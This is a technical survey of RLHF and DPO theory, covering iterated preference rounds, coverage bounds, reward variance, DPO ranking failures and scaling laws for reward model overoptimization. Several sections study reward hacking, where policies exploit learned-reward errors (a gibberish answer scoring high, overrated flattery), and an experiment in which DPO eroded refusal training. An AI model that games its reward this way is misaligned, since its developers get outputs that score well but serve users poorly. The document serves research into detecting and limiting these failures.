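The September reward model lost about 15 points of accuracy within a month. When annotators chatted with the characters live, its accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to between 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three, which is no better than guessing. Reward models trained on the later labels predicted them well, so the drop was not simply due to noisier labels. Some of it may reflect changes in users, characters or annotation questions, which would have happened even if the policy had stayed the same. An estimation bound for the September data would not have predicted the drop, whatever its cause.

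Regular retraining did not prevent a failure in version 12. The reward model for user traffic scored that version's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but the reward model for internal conversations did so 43.7% of the time, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model, and now try to keep such win rates below 65%.

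### What rounds do to the proofs

Ye and colleagues formalize the practice as a sequence of batches. In each round, the learner uses all the data so far to choose two policies, samples one response from each for every prompt in a large batch, and asks for preference labels. The responses in round two therefore depend on the labels from round one.

The Bradley–Terry likelihood still applies, since the chance of each label depends only on the two responses shown. But the proofs treat the pairs as given in advance, and in practice earlier labels can affect which pairs are compared later. Suppose a good response G has a true reward 1 higher than a standard response S, so annotators prefer G 73% of the time. In the first round they compare the two three times. If G wins at least twice, the next policy gives it often and annotators compare it with S another 97 times. If not, the policy drops G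 and nobody compares it again. G has an 18% chance of being dropped. Averaged over all outcomes, its observed win rate is 66%, which is below 73% because later comparisons correct the win rate when G starts well, but there are none to correct it when G is dropped.

Theorists handle this dependence with martingale inequalities, which allow each pair to depend on everything before it. This usually increases the error bound by a factor that grows only logarithmically with $n$. Such a bound holds in the example too, but it applies to error over the collected data, to which three comparisons of G contribute little.

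The shifting distribution is harder to fix. After four rounds of equal size, only a quarter of the pooled comparisons come from the newest policy, so the mean squared error on those pairs can be four times the average over the pool. Training on the pool then shifts the policy again, and it produces responses that no round has covered.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects this to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are applied to. A reward model is performatively stable if optimizing a policy against it, labelling that policy's responses and retraining on those labels produces the same reward model. An earlier theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly.

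Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally violates the last condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. With $\beta = 0.0001$, as in their experiments, changing the reward gap between two responses by 0.001 changes their odds under the exact optimal policy by a factor of about 22,000. Strong convexity also fails for an ordinary neural network. Even a stable reward model can be wrong about responses that its policy never gives, such as G after an unlucky first round.

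### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of annotators. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model labeled the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

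Policies from the first round collapsed once their KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats, and their average gold reward fell below zero. (A later section covers single-round overoptimization.) By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original supervised model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The learned and gold rewards also moved closer together from round to round.

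Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. By round four, however, the pooled reward model had four times as many comparisons as the first one, and there was no control with that many from the original policy. Two variants that kept the training set the same size provide better evidence for fresh data. One used only the latest round's comparisons, and the other sampled from all rounds. Both did much better than the first round, and sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. This agrees with the controlled comparison by Bai and colleagues, which also held the amount of data constant and used human judges.

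Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling the data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the reward models' scores or weights did not clearly improve on using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, by round four, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's endpoint could not recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still performed poorly.

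One reason may be that the KL penalty weakens when each round also uses the last policy as its reference. If the reward $r$ stays the same and each round reaches its exact optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are therefore equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.02$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* derives this for REBEL, a method that fits a policy to differences in reward. In its experiment, REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in round three and fell to 42.9% by round five. A version that subtracted the reward already built into the policy kept improving, reaching 44.1%. The difference is small but in the predicted direction.

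In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after four. Progress in the query-suggestion experiment also stopped after the third round. Three rounds is probably not a general limit, since version 14 of Meta's character model still raised engagement breadth by 8.8% over the production model it was tested against. But Meta was also changing the product and the training method, whereas the simulation repeated one procedure with tiny models and a fixed gold reward.

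### Why a second batch can be worth more than the first

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that collecting data in new rounds can save many comparisons. Its learner starts from the reference policy. In each round, it samples $n$ pairs of responses from the current policy, obtains labels, and fits DPO to the new batch alone. Discarding the old batches simplifies the proof because the pairs in a batch are independent given the current policy. The theorem does not show that discarding old batches is better than pooling all the batches.

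The policies are linear in fixed features, and $r_k$ is a bound on the distance between the weights of the policy in round $k$ and those of the best policy. The coverage constant $C(r)$ compares how much the features vary under the best policy with how much they vary under the least informative policy within distance $r$ of it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, one round gives

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

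A smaller distance means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. Suppose $C(r) = e^r$ and the starting distance is 10, so the initial coverage constant is about 22,000. With 22,000 comparisons per round, the distance falls from 10 to 1, then 0.011, then 0.007. Collecting all 66,000 comparisons on responses from the reference policy would reduce the distance only to about 0.58. Multiple rounds do not help if the batches are far too small. With 100 comparisons per round, the formula gives a distance of 15 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point.

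To reach a distance of $\varepsilon$ from a starting distance of $R$, the total numbers of comparisons are

$$\text{one batch: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{rounds: } \tilde O\!\left(\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

The first expression is a worst-case lower limit on the data needed by any method that uses only responses from the reference policy. Both methods need more data when initial coverage is poor, but with multiple rounds the coverage term no longer multiplies the precision term. For $R = 10$, $C(R) = 22{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first expression is 220 million and the second is 1 million. The paper's introduction gives the data requirement for multiple rounds as $C(R)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which omits the largest term in this example.

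The result removes the single-round assumption but keeps most of the others. It requires Bradley–Terry preferences, fixed features, a realizable best policy and exact minimization of the DPO loss. It also assumes that $\beta$ is about $1/R$, since otherwise the bound gains another exponential factor.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not measure coverage. In the first, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts over five rounds, using labels from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The Pythia model improved throughout, while a DPO model trained for five passes over the first batch levelled off early and then got worse. In the second, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-corrected win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds. Three passes over a fixed batch gave 41.3%.

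In both experiments, the policy trained in rounds saw several times as many distinct responses and labels, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. A fixed reward model also supplied the labels in place of annotators, but a developer who did the same would get a policy that converges on that reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

### Whether the learner needs a bonus for exploring

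A policy that stops producing a good response after three comparisons never corrects the mistake. The classical remedy is optimism, the reverse of pessimism, in which the learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses with little data so that it keeps trying them until its estimates are more certain. Calculating these bonuses is usually impractical for language models.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner can do without them. At each step, their algorithm draws one response from the policy that is optimal for the current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy, then refits the estimate to all the data. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best KL-penalized policy over $T$ steps, satisfies

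$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(e^{1/\beta}\; d_E\, \log\frac{N T}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $d_E$ measures how long new comparisons can keep revealing differences between the candidates. Because regret grows only with $\log T$, the average shortfall per step approaches zero quickly. The same rate holds for general preference models. The earlier result by Ye and colleagues for those models used optimism and implied regret of order $\sqrt T$.

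Greedy sampling works here because of the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward estimate gives each response between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does, so no response disappears completely. The draws from the reference policy also keep G in the comparisons at its original rate, so later comparisons can correct an unlucky start.

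Wu and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding bonuses adds a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ to the bound. This factor equals the worst-case coverage constant for rewards that span one point, and is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Because the bound is an upper bound, greedy sampling may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not rule out a large benefit from bonuses when $\beta$ is small.

In their simulations, with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling and optimism learned at similar rates, and optimism had slightly lower regret. This result is inconclusive because the extra factor is only 2.7 at that $\beta$, which makes it an easy case for greedy sampling.

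The coverage-improvement theorem also holds without bonuses if the first batch is large enough. For poor initial coverage, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proposes drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of responses chosen in advance to be as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on coverage. But choosing that set requires optimizing over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for text.

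Developers have simpler ways to keep the comparisons varied. Bai and colleagues deployed policies from different rounds side by side. Nie and colleagues drew alternative responses from a pool of models or prompted a model to rewrite them. These methods don't look specifically for responses whose reward is uncertain, so they lack the guarantee that an exploration bonus provides, but they can show annotators a discarded response again.

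## Training that reaches the exact optimum

New comparisons improve a policy only if training uses them well. Wherever the theorems define a reward model or a policy as the best one for some objective, they assume that the developer has found it. Real training stops after a limited number of gradient steps, often on purpose.

### The two optimizations behind the theorems

The theory first assumes that training finds the reward model that maximizes the likelihood. Training can come very close to this maximum when the features are fixed, but with a trainable network the exact maximum is hard to find and may not be desirable. Most pairs have a single label, and the loss on a pair keeps falling as the model widens the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. A network flexible enough to fit every label can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps without limit, as if people never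 disagreed. Theorists rule this out by bounding the rewards. Developers usually stop training early. Song and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model for one pass over the comparisons.

Theorists also assume that training finds the exact optimal policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) make this assumption explicit in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* with a "policy improvement oracle", which takes a reward function and a reference policy and returns the exact solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, for any prompt. With this oracle, they prove that the KL penalty can reduce the number of labels needed to come within a small $\epsilon$ of the best policy from order $1/\epsilon^2$ to order $1/\epsilon$. These rates don't include the oracle's computation.

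Zhao and colleagues suggest approximating the oracle by rejection sampling, among other methods. The developer draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The accepted responses follow the optimal policy exactly. But if rewards span one point and $\beta = 0.1$, each accepted response can take up to about 22,000 draws on average. The developer must still train a network to imitate the accepted responses.

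PPO and its relatives instead improve the objective by gradient steps. The objective is concave in the probabilities, so every local maximum is a global maximum if each probability can be adjusted freely. But it is not concave in a network's weights, or even in a table of logits (the unnormalized scores that a model converts into probabilities) with one entry per response. As a result, there are few proofs that gradient training gets close to the optimum in reasonable time.

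### Accurate rewards that train slowly

For a table of logits, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit $\theta_y$ of response $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, every one of these derivatives is close to zero, and training hardly moves.

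Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a bound on training time. They define the reward variance for a prompt as the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the current policy. Let $V$ be its average over the training prompts at the start of training. The time until the expected reward rises by a fixed amount is then at least of order

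$$V^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the learned reward and the true one. The proof shows that low variance makes the higher derivatives small as well as the initial gradient. Otherwise, the gradient might grow quickly once training began, and the bound would not follow.

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly, which doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. Suppose a policy gives a good response 10% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and there is no KL penalty. Two reward models both rank the good response first, one by a gap of 1 and the other by 0.01. The best policy is the same for both, but with exact gradients, training on the smaller gap takes 100 times as long to make the two responses equally likely. The smaller gap makes the reward variance 10,000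 times smaller, which raises the theorem's lower bound on training time only about 22-fold, so the bound is correct but loose here.

Training can be much faster with an inaccurate reward model than with a perfectly accurate one. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that makes it fast while ranking at most $2/|\mathcal Y|$ of response pairs correctly, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses, that is 0.2% of pairs. The second model only has to score one good response far above all the others, and it can rank every pair without that response wrongly. Training time with this model is at most on the order of one over the good response's starting probability, so training is guaranteed to be fast only if the policy already gives that response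 fairly often.

No reward model is best for every policy. If a reward model singles out one excellent response and scores all others equally, a policy that often gives that response may learn quickly, while one that almost never gives it gets a nearly constant reward and learns slowly. Best-of-N sampling avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

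To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B for six passes over a set of UltraFeedback prompts. They used a gold reward model as the true reward and varied the share of each learned reward model's training pairs that came from the policy. They also reduced the spread of the gold model's scores without changing their order. The table gives the variances after they put all rewards on the same scale.

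| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
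| Gold, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed gold reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For roughly the first two passes, one learned reward did better than the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94.

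These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is due largely to the squeezed model, which was built to be accurate and slow. Among the five learned models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so it is impossible to tell from those five which of the two matters. The two gold rewards provide cleaner evidence.

A second experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies of up to about 3 billion parameters. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed between policies. The least accurate one on RewardBench, at 65.4%, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but this rise did not lead to a higher true reward. High variance speeds up training towards the outputs a reward model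 scores highly, including those it overrates.

The proofs assume infinitely small steps and exact gradients, and the comparisons between reward models also assume a separate logit for every response. Real training estimates gradients from samples. Rescaling the rewards is an obvious remedy, since multiplying them all by 10 multiplies their variance by 100, but it also amplifies the sampling noise. This may explain why rescaling did not change the results in preliminary experiments.

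Developers have found it easier to change the prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance, and the paper therefore favours high-variance prompts. For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the policy passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 1% or 99% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes related methods that drop prompts with very high or very low pass rates. These choices speed up learning but shift the training prompts away from the distribution over which the theory maximizes average reward.

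### Rankings that training leaves wrong

DPO needs no policy gradient, so low reward variance does not slow it in the same way. It still stops far from its optimum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured this by ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the exact optimum of either RLHF or DPO satisfies

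$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When 73% of people prefer $y_w$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 22,000, or 10 nats. A rejected answer that is ten tokens shorter can start out 10 nats more likely because of its length alone, which would cancel this factor.

On pairs from AlpacaFarm, the formula gave median ideal accuracies of 93% to 99% for four open 7-billion-parameter models over a range of $\beta$ values. The models' actual accuracies were 40% to 42%. Part of the shortfall arises because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the actual accuracies to 53% or 54%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

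The ideal figures are probably too high. They are calculated as if a unanimous vote meant near-total agreement in the population, but four annotators would be unanimous 29% of the time even if the population were split 73 to 27. The calculation also assumes perfect training on the same preferences used in the test, whereas Llama 2 Chat, for example, was trained on Meta's own comparisons. The gap therefore reflects both incomplete optimization and a difference in data.

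In a controlled experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then checked how the models ranked the training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the gaps on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

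If the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ nats, DPO has corrected the ranking only when the loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a pair with $c = 10$ and to 0.007 for one with $c = 50$. The factor that multiplies a pair's gradient also shrinks as the loss falls, from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 for $c = 10$ and 0.007 for $c = 50$ by the time the ranking is corrected.

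But some of these rankings stay wrong even at the exact optimum. With a 73% preference, the optimum adds only 10 nats in favor of the preferred response, so a policy that starts 50 nats on the wrong side ends 40 nats on the wrong side. Correcting the ranking would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the reward. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy, RLHF and DPO still share this solution, so *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in inferring that the two methods optimize different objectives in such cases.

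Whether to override the penalty depends on what training is meant to achieve. Yang and colleagues add a constraint that pushes every preferred response above the rejected one. *FocalPO* (2025) addresses the same difficulty by giving less weight to wrongly ranked pairs and more to those the model already ranks correctly.

### When preferred responses become less likely

*DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both responses in a pair extends to held-out test pairs. The loss allows this as long as the rejected response's probability drops further, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

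*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied where probability moves during preference training. It began with the simplest case, a single prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred answer, each one token long. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

A small example shows how DPO can make the preferred response less likely. A language model scores each token by the inner product of a hidden vector with that token's vector. Suppose the token vectors have two entries, for affirmation and emphasis: $(-1, 0)$ for "No", $(-1.2, 1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0)$ for "Yes". If the token vectors are fixed and "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector along the difference between their vectors, $(0.2, -1)$. The negative meaning they share cancels,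 so the move reduces emphasis and slightly increases affirmation. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start at 50%, 10% and 40%, a move of five times that difference takes them to 14%, 0.02% and 85%. The loss still falls, because the odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 5 to about 900.

For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derive a score for how much a pair contributes to the effect. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

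$$\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

and it is high when the model represents the two responses similarly. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred responses lost probability, and in the groups with low scores they gained it. Edit distance, an earlier explanation based on the wording of the two responses, did not predict the effect.

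The effect can undo safety training. In the same study, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote pairs of answers to unsafe prompts and were then trained with DPO on their own pairs, with refusals labelled as better than compliance. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the data taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

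More complete optimization would not fix this failure, because many policies, including some that usually comply, have the same low loss on two refusals. The network's representations determine which of these policies gradient training reaches.

Falling probabilities can also be correct, since a mediocre answer that beat a worse one should lose probability if the policy has better answers available. Song and colleagues tested their account of how training extrapolates to unseen responses by simulating 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation, 500 responses had no features in common, and comparisons covered only half of them. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses,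 but without shared features the comparisons provided no information about which of those responses were good.

For ordinary instruction following, the effect is probably mild most of the time, since DPO has improved many models. The refusal experiment is a reason to check for it, by sampling from the trained policy, when both answers in most preference pairs do the same thing.

### Whether stopping short does harm

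If the reward is right, any shortfall from the optimum makes the policy worse. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the strongest empirical case for this view. They compare objectives that directly maximize a policy's win rate, a family that includes RLHF, and find that success in optimizing the objective predicts performance better than the choice of objective does. In theory these methods have advantages over DPO, but they do worse than expected because they are hard to optimize. They recommend running these methods with several random seeds, which would be unnecessary if training reliably reached the optimum.

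If the fitted reward is wrong, the exact optimum can be the worst policy. In the earlier example, response C is the worst of three, but it won its only comparison, so its fitted reward is 5, against 1 for A and 0 for B. The reference policy gives C 0.1% of the time, but without a KL penalty the exact optimum always gives C. Gradient training moves toward A first, because the derivative for each logit is multiplied by the response's probability, which is small for C. With exact gradients and a separate logit for each response, A reaches 95% after about 12 units of training time, while C falls below 0.05%. C becomes dominant only after well over 1,000 units. A developer who stops at 12 units gets the policy that a pessimistic method would give, without computing a confidence set.

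This protection would have held C back just as long if C had been the best response. It also does little about reward-model errors on common responses. If the reference policy flatters the user in 30% of its answers and the reward model overrates flattery, the gradient towards flattery is large from the first step. Stopping early also differs from raising $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ weakens the effect of every reward gap in the same proportion, whereas stopping early leaves mostly unchanged the responses that the policy rarely gives and the prompts on which its responses get similar scores.

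Some researchers build the restraint into the objective instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards maxima where the reward is flat, and adapts a proof that policies at such maxima keep their reward under small changes to their actions. Flatness around the starting policy slows training, but flatness at the end may mean that the score doesn't depend on a narrow quirk of the reward model.

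There is reason to stop DPO early even when the reward isn't mistaken. With one label per pair, its loss, like the reward model's, keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and others in which implicit rewards tend to infinity and even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability. When Song and colleagues trained DPO for five passes over the data, the policy moved steadily further from the reference policy, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

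It is hard to know when to stop training. Chen and colleagues followed a Pythia-2.8B model through one pass of DPO, with GPT-4 judging its answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the weights moved further from their starting point, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so a developer who stopped at the lowest test loss would have stopped too late. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate, which requires sampling answers from each version and collecting new judgments.

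## The prediction that optimizing a learned reward eventually backfires

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's answers get worse while the learned reward is still rising. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a small model for too long against its reward model, then asked it to name a company that gives back to the community. The model produced a string of phrases such as "quality and quality and ensure compliance". The learned reward for this answer was 7.1, while the gold reward model, a larger one that stood in for human judgment, gave it −0.9.

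### Why the theory expects trouble

Suppose the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. The estimation bound then limits $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square error in the fitted reward gap between two of its responses. If one of the two comes from a different policy $\pi$, the average size of the error can be larger, but it is at most

$$\sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

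This follows from rewriting the average over $\pi$ as a weighted average over the reference policy and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. $C(\pi)$ is 1 before training and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely gave. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this inequality.

Optimization also favours responses whose errors raise their fitted reward. Suppose 64 responses have independent true rewards and independent errors, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest fitted reward scores about 3.3 points above average, but only about 1.7 of those points are true reward, and the rest are error.

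The chosen response is still better than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that with independent normal errors like these, the true reward always rises with the learned reward. A decline in true reward therefore requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the data. For instance, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. The theory predicts a widening gap between learned and true reward, and it allows but doesn't require the true reward to fall.

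### The curves that OpenAI measured

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-3 series. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against those reward models, and tracked the reward the gold-standard model assigned.

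They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence has a simple formula. If no two responses tie, a response that outscores a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses becomes $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

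For best-of-64 this is $4.16 - 0.98$, or about 3.17 nats, so $d$ is 1.78. Yang and colleagues note that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero for every $n$.

Two curves described how the gold reward changed, relative to the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

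The coefficients are fitted to the measurements, and the $\beta$s are unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. If the peak came at best-of-64, a developer would need about 890,000 samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

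Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The evidence for the other formula is weaker, and that formula can't be right near the start of training because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

Optimizing against larger reward models gave higher gold rewards, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fit every size, while $\beta$ fell as size increased. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the pattern was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, whereas four times as much data helped substantially. This supports the theory's claim that the problem is missing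 information about responses.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The rising part of the curve now has an exact explanation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the closed-form solution, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant. Averaging under each policy and subtracting gives the largest possible gain in the reward being optimized:

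$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, the right side equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the gain is proportional to $d$. At 3.17 nats the limit is $2.52\sigma$, and best-of-64 achieves about $2.34\sigma$. In experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-$n$ also came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, and warned against using KL to compare methods.

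Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing relation between data and optimization. In their simplified model, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to exploit. Since the divergence of best-of-$n$ is about $\log n - 1$, ten times as much data supports roughly ten times as many samples.

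The growth they measured fits this bound. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it can hardly be distinguished from the predicted form using these data. The researchers used the gold reward to locate each peak, and a developer wouldn't have that reward. They left policy training and human preferences to future work.

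DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven penalty strengths each. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which use different losses on the same implicit rewards. For all three methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model declined little or not at all when trained with IPO.

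The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. It is therefore well established that the win rates rise and then fall, but not which formula describes them. The decline remained after correcting for length, so the policies weren't simply exploiting a preference for long answers.

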